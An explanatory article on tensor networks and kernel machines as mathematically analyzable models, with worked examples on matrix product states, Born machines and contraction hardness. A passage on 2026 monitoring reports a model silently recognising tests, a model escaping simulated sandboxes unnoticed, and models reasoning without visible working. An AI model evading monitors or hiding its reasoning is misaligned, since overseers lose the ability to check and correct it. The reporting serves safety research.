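# Tensor network and kernel models as mathematically analyzable alternatives to neural networks

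## What makes a model mathematically analyzable, and why does that matter for safety?

Tensor networks and kernel machines are two families of machine-learning models. Researchers can calculate some facts about their behaviour exactly, or prove bounds on it, without running the models on examples. Physicists developed tensor networks to describe systems of many quantum particles, and kernel machines were among the leading methods of machine learning in the 1990s and 2000s. Neural networks then overtook both on most tasks. Safety is part of the reason for renewed interest in these older models, because organisations now use neural networks where failures have serious consequences and nobody can prove much about what the networks will do.

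A trained model is a function that takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a scan, and returns an output $f(x)$, such as a score for each possible diagnosis. The formula for $f$ contains adjustable numbers called parameters. Training automatically changes them until the outputs fit a set of examples, after which they stay fixed. Anyone who has the model file can then compute $f(x)$ for any single $x$, but it is harder to establish that a statement holds for all $x$.

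### Why neural networks resist proof

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinearity, usually a very simple one. A common choice is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying by one matrix and then by another is the same as multiplying once by their product, so without nonlinearities the whole network could represent only straight lines and flat planes. Nonlinearities let the network represent more complicated functions, but they also make it harder to prove things about the network.

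The function $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 up to $x=2$. A quick proof of its range would bound each ReLU unit separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 2. This bound is correct but three times too wide. Finding the exact range requires splitting the problem at $x=1$, where the second unit switches on, and treating each piece as a straight line. A network with $n$ such units has up to $2^n$ patterns of on and off, which is about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 units. Many patterns never occur and good software skips many others, but this exponential growth is the basic problem.

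### Testing, interpretability and verification

Testing means running the model on a finite set of inputs. It takes little effort and works on any model. If 10,000 randomly drawn inputs produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. But this bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way, and an attacker will search for other inputs that make the model fail. Even a small greyscale image, 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, has about $10^{1888}$ possible versions, which is too many to test.

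Interpretability is the attempt to understand how a model computes its outputs. *A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI* (Goessmann, Schütte and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic explainability, which comes from a model's architecture, from post-hoc interpretation, which analyses a model after training. The natural language autoencoder is a recent post-hoc method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's activations (the lists of numbers inside it) in English, and another copy to rebuild the activations from those descriptions. During a pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but did not mention this in its written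 output. The training rewarded accurate reconstruction but did not explicitly reward faithful explanation, so the team had to corroborate its findings with independent methods.

Verification means proving that a model meets a stated specification for every input in a stated set. A certificate is a proved bound for one model and one input or region, typically a distance within which the predicted class cannot change. The need for a specification limits what can be verified. "The class stays the same when every pixel changes by less than 1%" is a specification, but "the diagnosis is right" is not unless someone can define "right" mathematically.

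A model is analyzable if a practical amount of computation can give exact or provably bounded answers to specific questions about its behaviour over many inputs. This differs from interpretability, because someone can compute the exact average output of a model with a million parameters without knowing what any of the parameters does.

### Four questions

A model is analyzable with respect to some question, and it can do well on one and badly on the next. Four questions matter most for safety:

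1. *Average behaviour.* What is the mean of $f(x)$ when $x$ follows a stated probability distribution? A hospital would ask this to learn how often a classifier raises an alarm across its patients.
2. *Equivalence.* Do two models $f$ and $g$ give the same output for every input? This comes up whenever an engineer compresses or updates a model and wants to know whether anything changed.
3. *Attribution.* Which inputs caused an output? The inputs may be parts of the case at hand, such as pixels, or examples from the training data.
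4. *Worst case.* What is the largest or smallest value of $f(x)$ over a stated region? Robustness certificates belong here.

A toy function illustrates all four. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+2x_1x_2$, where each input is 0 or 1. The inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) give the values 0, 0, 1 and 3. If the four inputs are equally likely, the average is 1. Multiplying out $x_1(1+2x_2)$ gives $f$, so the two expressions are equivalent. If high values are the dangerous ones, the worst case is 3.

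Attribution is harder. Starting from (1,1), switching $x_1$ off lowers the output by 3, and switching $x_2$ off lowers it by 2. These effects total 5, more than the entire output. Because the two inputs interact, we must define "caused" before calculating each input's share, and different definitions give different shares.

With 100 inputs instead of two, a table of all the cases would have about $1.3\times10^{30}$ rows, but a function of the same type whose terms each multiply at most two inputs has at most 5,051 coefficients. If the inputs are independent, one pass through the coefficients gives the average output. Comparing coefficients shows whether two such functions are equivalent. But nobody knows a shortcut that always finds the worst case, even though the function is about as simple and open to inspection as a function of 100 interacting inputs could be.

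### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Those tasks differ in how fast the number of steps grows with the size $n$ of the problem. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. For $n=100$, $n^3$ is a million steps, which a laptop finishes almost at once, whereas $2^n$ is more steps than any computer could finish.

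A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, as a completed sudoku can. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe none exists. A problem is #P-hard (read "sharp-P hard") if it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, rather than finding just one.

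Answering a worst-case question means searching over inputs, and the usual obstacle is NP-hardness. Maximising the 100-input function is NP-hard in general, and so is deciding whether a ReLU network can ever break a stated rule. Averages can be #P-hard because computing them can require counting. The average of a yes-or-no function over $n$ binary inputs, for example, is the number of yes answers divided by $2^n$. Both kinds of hardness describe whole classes of problems, including the hardest cases, so a particular trained model may be far easier to analyse. Restricting a model's structure can also remove the hardness for a given question altogether.

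### Tensors and contraction

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index, a matrix has two, and a colour image has three (row, column and colour channel). Contraction means multiplying tensors and summing over the indices they share. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, use ordinary matrix multiplication as their example, $C_{ij}=\sum_k A_{ik}B_{kj}$, where the sum runs over the shared index $k$. With a matrix and a vector:

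$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=\begin{pmatrix}5\\6\end{pmatrix}$$

$$Av=\begin{pmatrix}1\cdot5+2\cdot6\\3\cdot5+4\cdot6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}17\\39\end{pmatrix}$$

The toy function above is a contraction too. Contracting its coefficient matrix $T=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ with the vectors $(1,x_1)$ and $(1,x_2)$ gives $x_1+2x_1x_2$. Replacing $x_1$ and $x_2$ with their mean, ½, gives the average over all inputs, $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot2\cdot\tfrac12=1$. This is the same answer as before, obtained without evaluating the function at any individual input. The method works because the inputs are independent and the function is linear in each of them separately. It would fail with a ReLU. If $z$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is ½, but the ReLU of the average is 0.

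The coefficient tensor for $n$ inputs has $n$ indices and $2^n$ entries, so 50 inputs require about $10^{15}$ numbers. A tensor network represents this large tensor as many small ones joined by contractions. Goessmann and colleagues note that this can reduce storage from exponential to polynomial in the number of indices.

A tensor network can be compact to store but still hard to compute with. Goessmann and colleagues also represent logical formulas as tensors of zeros and ones, and summing all the entries of such a tensor counts the ways to make the formula true. This counting problem is #P-hard, so contracting an arbitrary tensor network is too. The difficulty depends on the network's shape. If the small tensors form a chain, known as a matrix product state, one can contract them from one end to the other, and this takes only modest computation as long as the indices joining them stay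 small.

### Kernels

A kernel is a function $k(x,y)$ that scores how similar two inputs are. (Not every score qualifies: for any set of inputs, the table of pairwise similarities must be symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues.) A kernel machine computes its output as a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training examples, $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)$. Suppose the kernel is $k(x,y)=e^{-(x-y)^2}$, and there are two training examples, one at 0 with weight +1 and one at 2 with weight −1. For a new input at 0.5:

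$$k(0.5,\,0)=e^{-0.25}\approx0.779,\qquad k(0.5,\,2)=e^{-2.25}\approx0.105$$

$$f(0.5)\approx0.779-0.105=0.674$$

If the sign of $f$ is the predicted class, the prediction here is positive, and the sum shows how much each training example contributed to it. This only partly answers the attribution question, because training sets all the weights jointly, so deleting one example would also change the weights of the others.

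The formula also yields a certificate, a distance within which the output can't change sign. The slope of this kernel never exceeds about 0.858 in size, so with weights of +1 and −1 the slope of $f$ never exceeds twice that, about 1.716. An output of 0.674 therefore can't reach zero within a distance of 0.674/1.716, or roughly 0.39, and computing this bound takes one division and no search. The sign flips at $x=1$, which is 0.5 away, so the certificate is correct but somewhat cautious.

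### Interpretability and monitoring in late 2026

Nobody has a comparable proof for the largest neural networks. Their developers rely on testing, interpretability and monitoring the models in use, and doubts about the last two have grown.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms completely, by splitting it into components and describing how they interact. In December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year, toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) described its pivot away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) drew on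 a case from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet in which steering the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. Both teams still work on interpretability, and Lindsey argues that present-day safety work needs more of it. But neither still has a complete explanation, which might have served as the basis for proofs, as its main goal.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The monitor is now often another language model, which reads the first model's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering), or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties monitorability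 depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest of the simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a model can reach) without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, against under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor saw only its actions, not its reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps.

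*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and a team at OpenAI, 2026) reports that models which predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. The team calls its measures imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. Lindsey concludes that monitors which inspect activations directly have become more urgent. These findings also make a provable property of a tensor network or kernel machine more valuable, if the model can do a useful job.

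### The case for narrow models in high-stakes uses

The argument for such models predates the current language models. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people who make high-stakes decisions to use models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining black-box models after the fact. She argued that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equal to the original model and make it unnecessary. She also disputed that black boxes are reliably more accurate. In criminal justice, a few short rules about age, sex and criminal history predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. Her argument applies only in part to tensor networks and kernel machines, because she had in mind models that a person can read, and these can mostly be analyzed mathematically but not read.

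Supporters of tensor networks have since argued that analyzable models would be affordable for narrow tasks, where models are small. A neural network for medical imaging has roughly 10 to 150 million parameters, while Tarasov and colleagues put the large language models now in production at tens to hundreds of billions. Even if an analyzable replacement needed ten times the training, a hospital or a bank could afford it, and might gladly pay for a model that engineers can debug cleanly and that keeps working when the hospital buys a new scanner. General black-box models would still be used where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, such as in mathematics with computer-checked proofs. Some researchers are also rebuilding transformers, the architecture behind language models, as tensor networks, but the cost argument holds even if only the small models are replaced.

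A working alternative would also give regulators something to require. In 1987 the American College of Radiology began offering voluntary accreditation for mammogram quality. Only half of the facilities applied, and only half of those passed. Congress made accreditation compulsory in 1992. Regulators can act faster after a disaster. When seven people died from cyanide-laced Tylenol in 1982, US regulators were able to require tamper-evident packaging within two months because manufacturers already knew how to make it.

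All of this assumes that the analyzable model exists and is good enough. The tenfold figure comes from a thought experiment, not a measurement, and the same supporters concede that tensor networks have not solved interpretability. Researchers can write down a tensor network's computation exactly, but they still have no agreed definition of a "feature" or a "circuit", the units they hope to break it into.

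The plausible tasks for analyzable models have fixed inputs and a short list of possible outputs, which makes a specification easier to write. One example is medical classification, such as sorting heartbeat traces or tissue images by diagnosis. Doctors would care about the attribution question, and whoever approves the device would care about the worst-case question. Another is intrusion detection, which labels network traffic as normal or hostile. An adversary picks the inputs there, so good average behaviour is only limited reassurance. A third candidate is monitoring, where a small analyzable model reads a large network's activations and flags problems.

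Sceptics expect general neural networks to take these jobs anyway, and history gives them some support. Logical and probabilistic models have long offered explicit structure, but Goessmann and colleagues observe that the field mostly neglected them because black-box neural models succeeded. A general model can also read the scan together with the patient's notes and referral letter, which a narrow classifier with fixed inputs can't do. Buyers can see benchmark accuracy more easily than the value of a proof. AISI already lists critical national infrastructure and financial services among the settings where AI agents may work.

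Whether a regulator should require an analyzable model depends largely on how much less accurate it is. A regulator could reasonably require an analyzable tumour classifier for its guarantees if it missed one more tumour per thousand than a general model, but requiring one that missed fifty more per thousand would harm patients. Lower accuracy matters least when the analyzable model is used for monitoring, because the general model still performs the main task and the analyzable one only has to be accurate enough to monitor it.

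## How does a matrix product state model work?

A matrix product state computes its output by multiplying a sequence of matrices, one for each input. The value of each input determines which matrix is used. Physicists have used this form since the 1990s. *Supervised Learning With Quantum-Inspired Tensor Networks* (Stoudenmire and Schwab, 2016) adapted both the form and the physicists' method of optimising it to classify images of handwritten digits. Most later work on matrix product states as classifiers starts from this approach.

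### From inputs to output

The first step turns each input into a short feature vector of $d$ numbers. For a pixel $x$ between 0 (white) and 1 (black), Stoudenmire and Schwab used two numbers:

$$\phi(x)=\left(\cos\tfrac{\pi x}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\pi x}{2}\right)$$

White becomes (1,0), black becomes (0,1), and greys fall in between.

Each position $j$ in the chain has $d$ matrices of its own, $A_j^1,\dots,A_j^d$, whose entries are the parameters that training adjusts. The feature vector mixes them into a single matrix, and the model then multiplies these matrices in order, with a fixed vector at each end so that the result is one number:

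$$M_j(x_j)=\sum_{s=1}^{d}\phi_s(x_j)\,A_j^{s},\qquad f(x)=\ell^{\top}M_1(x_1)\,M_2(x_2)\cdots M_n(x_n)\,r$$

In a purely black-and-white image, each pixel selects one of two matrices without mixing them. A classifier needs one output per class, so one position in the chain holds a separate set of matrices for each class. The predicted class is the one whose output has the largest magnitude.

Each matrix is $\chi$ by $\chi$, where $\chi$ is the bond dimension, so the chain has about $nd\chi^2$ parameters. The full coefficient tensor it represents has $d^n$ entries. Stoudenmire and Schwab shrank their images to 14 by 14 pixels and used bond dimensions up to 120, which gives at most about 6 million parameters instead of $2^{196}\approx10^{59}$.

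Evaluating the model takes little computation if one starts with the vector at the left end and multiplies by one matrix at a time. The intermediate result never has more than $\chi$ numbers, and the whole calculation takes on the order of $nd\chi^2$ multiplications, about as many as there are parameters. A chain with a large enough bond dimension can represent any tensor, but in the worst case the bond dimension must be $d^{n/2}$, and the chain is then no more compact than the full tensor.

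The feature map also links these models to kernel machines. The inner product of two images' feature vectors gives the similarity score $\prod_j\cos\frac{\pi}{2}(x_j-y_j)$, which is a valid kernel. Unlike a kernel machine, a matrix product state stores the weights on the features themselves, in compressed form.

### A worked example: even parity

A string of bits has even parity if it contains an even number of 1s. A function that returns 1 for even strings and 0 for odd ones needs a bond dimension of only 2. The matrix for 0 is the identity, which changes nothing, and the matrix for 1 swaps the two entries of a vector:

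$$A^0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \ell=r=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The vector (1,0) stands for "even so far" and (0,1) for "odd so far". For the string 101, the vector starts at (1,0), changes to (0,1), stays there for the 0, and changes back to (1,0). The final vector's dot product with $r$ is 1, so the model accepts the string. For 100, the vector ends at (0,1), and the dot product is 0.

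A bond dimension of 1 would not be enough, because the output would then be a product of three numbers, one per bit. For the model to accept 000 and 110, every number in those two products must be nonzero. The product for 100 uses only numbers that appear in those two, so its output would also be nonzero.

To count the accepted strings, replace the choice at each position with the sum of the two matrices:

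$$S=A^0+A^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S^3=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \ell^{\top}S^3r=4$$

Multiplying out $(A^0+A^1)^3$ gives eight products, one for each three-bit string, so this single calculation adds up the model's outputs on all eight strings. The total is 4 out of 8.

For 100 bits, the same method takes about 100 products of 2-by-2 matrices and gives $2^{99}$, or about $6.3\times10^{29}$. Running the model on every string would take $2^{100}$ evaluations. The method also works when the strings aren't equally likely. If each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.01, we use the matrix $0.99A^0+0.01A^1$, and the probability of an even string is $(1+0.98^{100})/2\approx0.566$.

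The chain structure makes the model compact. Parity on 100 bits needs about $2^{100}$ terms when it is written as a sum of products of inputs, like the toy function $x_1+2x_1x_2$.

### Many parameter settings, one function

Between any two neighbouring matrices one can insert an invertible matrix $G$ followed by its inverse. The pair cancels, so the function stays the same, but the parameters change once each neighbour absorbs its half. Physicists call this gauge freedom. For the parity model, a convenient choice is:

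$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^{-1}A^0G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^{-1}A^1G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The end vectors become (1,1) and (½,½). The swap is gone, and the model now computes $\tfrac12\left(1+(-1)^k\right)$, where $k$ is the number of 1s. The function is the same, but a reader would describe the first set of matrices as a machine with two states and the second as a formula with alternating signs.

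Individual entries of a trained matrix product state therefore have no fixed meaning. Each bond contributes $\chi^2$ redundant degrees of freedom, which add up to about half of the parameters when $d=2$. *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues, 2026) describes work that uses this redundancy to keep a model's parameters from leaking its training data.

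Gauge freedom also lets us choose the most convenient of the equivalent settings. In the canonical form, every tensor except one, the centre, preserves lengths. When such a tensor is reshaped into a matrix, its columns (or its rows, if it lies to the right of the centre) are perpendicular and have length 1. The sum of the squares of all $d^n$ entries of the full tensor then equals the sum of the squares of the centre's entries. One pass along the chain puts any matrix product state into this form. Tree networks have an equivalent form, but Valverde and colleagues note that networks with loops, such as grids, generally have no exact centre of this kind.

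### Training

Stoudenmire and Schwab trained their classifier by sweeping back and forth along the chain and improving two neighbouring tensors at a time. The method comes from the density matrix renormalization group, an algorithm from 1992 for finding the lowest-energy states of quantum systems. Each step works as follows:

1. Contract the two neighbouring tensors into one larger tensor $B$, and hold the rest of the chain fixed.
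2. Pass every training example through the fixed parts of the chain, which reduces it to a small tensor of the same shape as $B$. The output is now linear in $B$.
3. Change $B$ by a small gradient step. Under the squared-error loss, each example contributes its error multiplied by its reduced tensor.
4. Reshape $B$ into a matrix and split it into two tensors again with a singular value decomposition. This writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with a size called its singular value. Keep the largest pieces, drop the rest, and move on to the next pair.

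With $d=2$ and a bond dimension of 120, the matrix in the last step has 240 rows, so it splits into up to 240 pieces, of which at most 120 are kept. If a matrix had singular values 3, 1 and 0.1, dropping the last would change it by about 3% of its norm. When the chain is in canonical form, the best truncation of $B$ is also the best truncation of the full tensor at that bond. The number of pieces kept can vary from bond to bond, so the bond dimension can grow where more pieces are needed to represent the data.

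Truncating one bond optimally does not guarantee the best chain overall. Li, Precup and Rabusseau (2020), in *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, point out that finding the best approximation of a tensor at a fixed bond dimension is NP-hard, though truncating bond by bond gives an approximation close to the best one.

The amount of computation in a sweep is proportional to $d^3\chi^3$ multiplied by the numbers of inputs, classes and training examples. In Stoudenmire and Schwab's 2016 experiments, two or three sweeps were usually enough, but each used the entire training set. They also tried computing gradients from small random batches, as is standard for neural networks, but could not match the accuracy of the full gradient.

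The alternative to sweeping is to update all the tensors at once by gradient descent, as with a neural network. Glasser, Sweke and colleagues (2019) trained their models this way, on batches of data, in *Expressive power of tensor-network factorizations for probabilistic modeling*. Pomarico, Magnifico and colleagues (2026) still used sweeping in *A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks*, with two-site updates and almost the same feature map, to separate patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder from healthy people based on 30 measurements from each person's brain scan.

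### Born machines

A matrix product state can also represent a probability distribution, for instance over images or strings. The difficulty is that its output may be negative, and Glasser and colleagues note that there is no clear way to force a chain with real entries to stay non-negative everywhere. A Born machine avoids the problem by squaring the output:

$$p(x)=\frac{f(x)^2}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{x}f(x)^2$$

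The name refers to the Born rule of quantum mechanics, which turns a wave function into probabilities in the same way. In *Unsupervised Generative Modeling Using Matrix Product States*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained such models on images by maximising the probability of the training data.

The constant $Z$ is a sum over $d^n$ inputs. In many other generative models, such as Boltzmann machines, the equivalent constant is infeasible to compute. In a matrix product state model, squaring places two copies of the chain side by side to form a ladder, and contracting the ladder from one end to the other takes about $nd\chi^3$ operations. In canonical form, $Z$ is the sum of the squares of the centre tensor's entries.

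The same calculation gives marginal probabilities, which cover only some of the variables. One fixes the value at each position of interest and sums over all values at every other position, as in the parity count. Dividing one marginal by another gives a conditional probability.

Sampling then draws one variable at a time. For a Born machine built from the three-bit parity model, each of the four even strings has probability ¼. The first bit is 0 or 1 with probability ½ each. If it is 1, the second bit is again 0 or 1 with equal probability, and if the second is 0, the third must be 1. The samples follow the model's distribution exactly, though that distribution may still fit the real one poorly.

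Sampling from a Boltzmann machine instead requires a long random walk that flips bits and can get stuck. Han and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that has memorised its training strings and assigns zero probability to everything else. No walk that flips one bit at a time can move between isolated strings, but direct sampling still works. A matrix product state can also start from any known values and sample the rest, such as the missing part of an image.

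Training can recover the parity solution from examples. In *Probabilistic Modeling with Matrix Product States*, Stokes and Terilla (2019) trained a model on roughly 10,500 of the 20-bit even strings, or 2% of them. The best bond dimension was 3, and the model fitted unseen even strings nearly as well as those it had trained on. Restricted Boltzmann machines, a common simplified version of Boltzmann machines, had done badly on parity in earlier work, even with every string available. *Modeling Sequences with Quantum States* (2019) works out what the individual tensors contain after training on parity. One of them, written as a matrix, has one row for even strings and one for odd, matching the two states of the hand-built model.

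Training that succeeds on parity can fail on other simple distributions. Tang, Khoo and Ying (2025), in *Initialization and training of matrix product state probabilistic models*, used 16 two-valued variables arranged in a ring, each directly influencing its two neighbours. The model arranges the variables in a chain, so variables 1 and 16, which are neighbours in the ring, sit at opposite ends. A bond dimension of 4 can represent the distribution exactly. Yet with 32,768 samples and random starting values, gradient descent settled on a model that captured almost none of the link between variables 1 and 16. Raising the bond dimension to 20 did not help, and two-site sweeps also failed.

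Tang and colleagues found that either of two changes led to the correct solution. One was to use natural gradient descent, which limits how far each step changes the full tensor, not the parameters, and is therefore unaffected by gauge freedom. The other was to start from a rough estimate of the distribution instead of random numbers. Anyone could have detected the original failure by calculating the model's exact correlation between variables 1 and 16 and comparing it with the data, but they would have had to think of checking that pair.

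### Hidden Markov models and weighted automata

Statisticians and computer scientists had been using close relatives of matrix product states for decades. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence of observations driven by a state that nobody sees. Take a machine that is either working or faulty and switches between the two with probability 0.1 at each step. A sensor raises an alarm with probability 0.8 if the machine is faulty and 0.2 if it is working. Each observation has a matrix, whose entries multiply the probability of moving from one state to another by the probability of that observation in the new state:

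$$A^{\text{alarm}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.18&0.08\\0.02&0.72\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{\text{quiet}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.02\\0.08&0.18\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row and column stand for "working". If both states are equally likely at the start, the probability of two alarms in a row is

$$(0.5,\ 0.5)\,A^{\text{alarm}}A^{\text{alarm}}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=0.322$$

Two independent alarms would have probability 0.25. The formula is a matrix product state with non-negative entries and a bond dimension equal to the number of hidden states. Glasser and colleagues also show how to turn any non-negative matrix product state into a hidden Markov model. The number of states stays manageable in both directions, so hidden Markov models and non-negative matrix product states are the same kind of model.

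A weighted automaton, such as the parity model, multiplies one matrix per symbol in the same way, but its matrices can have negative entries and its outputs need not be probabilities. It uses the same matrices at every position, so it can process strings of any length. In *Quantum Tensor Networks, Stochastic Processes, and Weighted Automata*, Srinivasan, Miller and colleagues (2020) proved that matrix product states with identical tensors at every position are equivalent, for very long sequences, to weighted automata that compute probabilities. Li and colleagues proved a similar equivalence with recurrent neural networks that multiply their state by the input at each step and apply no nonlinearity.

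These equivalences let results from one field apply in another. One such result gives the smallest bond dimension, or number of states, needed to represent a function. It uses a table with a row for every possible beginning of a string, a column for every possible ending, and the function's value for the combined string in each cell. The table's rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows, equals this minimum. For parity, the table has only two different rows, one for even beginnings and one for odd. For strings of $a$s followed by the same number of $b$s, every additional $a$ gives a new independent row, so no finite weighted automaton can recognise them at all lengths.

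Spectral learning is another way to train the model. It estimates part of the table from data, factorises that part, and calculates the matrices directly from the factors. Given unlimited data and a large enough part of the table, it provably recovers the right function, a guarantee that gradient descent and sweeping lack.

Whether a Born machine or a hidden Markov model (a non-negative chain) is more compact depends on the distribution. Glasser and colleagues proved that some distributions over $2N$ binary variables need a bond dimension of only 2 as a Born machine but at least $N$ as a non-negative chain. Others need only 2 as a non-negative chain, but a Born machine with real entries needs at least the number of primes up to $2^{N+1}$, which is 309 for 20 variables. They recommend a more general model, the locally purified state, which adds a second set of summed indices and avoids both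 problems with moderately more computation.

### Probabilistic circuits

Probabilistic circuits generalise hidden Markov models. A circuit starts from simple distributions over single variables and combines them through weighted sums and products to compute the probability of the input. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions under which marginals can be computed exactly and efficiently. The terms of each sum must cover the same variables (smoothness), and the factors of each product must share no variables (decomposability).

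Decomposability matters because a sum over separate variables splits into smaller sums:

$$\sum_{x,y}g(x)\,h(y)=\Big(\sum_x g(x)\Big)\Big(\sum_y h(y)\Big)$$

If $g$ and $h$ both depended on $x$, this step would generally give the wrong answer. A hidden Markov model satisfies both conditions, because each matrix multiplication consists of sums and products, and each product brings in one new observation. General circuits can also branch like trees and group the variables differently in different parts of the circuit. This definition requires non-negative weights, so a Born machine with negative entries is not a probabilistic circuit, although its marginals can also be computed exactly.

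### Why chains and trees are easy and grids are hard

Contracting a chain takes little computation because cutting it at any point severs only one bond. Everything to the left of the cut reduces to $\chi$ numbers, however many inputs lie there. Cutting one bond in a tree also separates a branch from the rest, so one can contract the tree from the leaves to the root with about $\chi^3$ operations per junction.

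A two-dimensional grid would suit images better, but every cut from top to bottom severs a whole column of bonds. For a 28-by-28 grid, the intermediate result has $2^{28}$ entries (about 270 million) with a bond dimension of 2, and $10^{28}$ with a bond dimension of 10. A better order of contraction can reduce this for particular grids, but probably not for all of them, because grids, like arbitrary tensor networks, can encode the #P-hard problem of counting the ways to make a logical formula true.

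To see how, take a formula made of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several conditions to hold, such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_3$ is false". Give each variable a column and each clause a row. Down each column, the bonds carry the variable's value, 0 or 1, unchanged. Along each row, the bonds carry a 0 that changes to 1 at the first variable whose value satisfies the clause. A vector at the end of the row multiplies the result by 1 if the final bit is 1 and by 0 if not. Contracting the grid therefore counts the combinations of values that satisfy every clause. Every bond in this grid has dimension 2, so small bonds do not make grids easy to contract in general.

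Researchers who use grids therefore mostly contract them approximately. That may be good enough for prediction, but without a proved error bound the result is only an estimate. Some networks with loops can still be contracted efficiently. For example, the multiscale entanglement renormalization ansatz (MERA) adds tensors between the branches of a tree in a pattern that allows this.

### How dependence fades with distance

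Chains pay for their easy contraction with a limited ability to connect distant inputs. In the alarm example, summing over an unobserved step multiplies by $A^{\text{alarm}}+A^{\text{quiet}}$, which is just the matrix of transition probabilities:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.8. The first corresponds to the long-run average, which does not depend on the starting state. The second corresponds to the difference between starting in one state and starting in the other, which is multiplied by 0.8 at every step. The covariance between two alarms $k$ steps apart is $0.09\times0.8^k$, which is 0.072 for neighbouring steps, about 0.01 after ten steps and about 0.000001 after fifty.

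The same exponential decay occurs in any chain that repeats the same tensors, as long as one eigenvalue is larger in magnitude than all the others. Srinivasan and colleagues give the typical range as roughly $1/(1-|\lambda_2|/|\lambda_1|)$, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the two largest eigenvalues. Here that is about five steps. A larger bond dimension allows more eigenvalues and slower decay, and Stoudenmire and Schwab point out that a sum of several exponentials can approximate a slower curve over quite long distances. But with a fixed bond dimension, the decay eventually becomes exponential. At a distance of 1,000, a dependence that falls as $1/k$ has dropped to a thousandth, while $0.8^k$ is about $10^{-97}$.

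Chains with tied largest eigenvalues are exceptions to this rule. For example, if a distribution contains only the strings 000…0 and 111…1, any bit determines all the others, however far away they are, and a bond dimension of 2 is enough to represent the distribution. But almost any small change to the parameters breaks the tie.

The rule also covers only the statistical link between two positions when the values between them are unknown. For example, any two bits in a randomly chosen 100-bit string with even parity are independent. Yet flipping the first bit of any 100-bit string flips its parity, so the parity model's output depends fully on an input 99 steps away.

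Tree tensor networks preserve dependence between distant inputs better than matrix product states, because the path up through the branches and down again is usually shorter than the path along a chain. In a balanced binary tree, inputs $k$ positions apart are typically about $2\log_2k$ bonds apart. If each bond multiplies the dependence by 0.8, it falls roughly as $k^{-0.64}$, leaving around 1% at a distance of 1,000. Neighbouring inputs on opposite sides of the root are an exception, since the path between them is as long as any in the tree.

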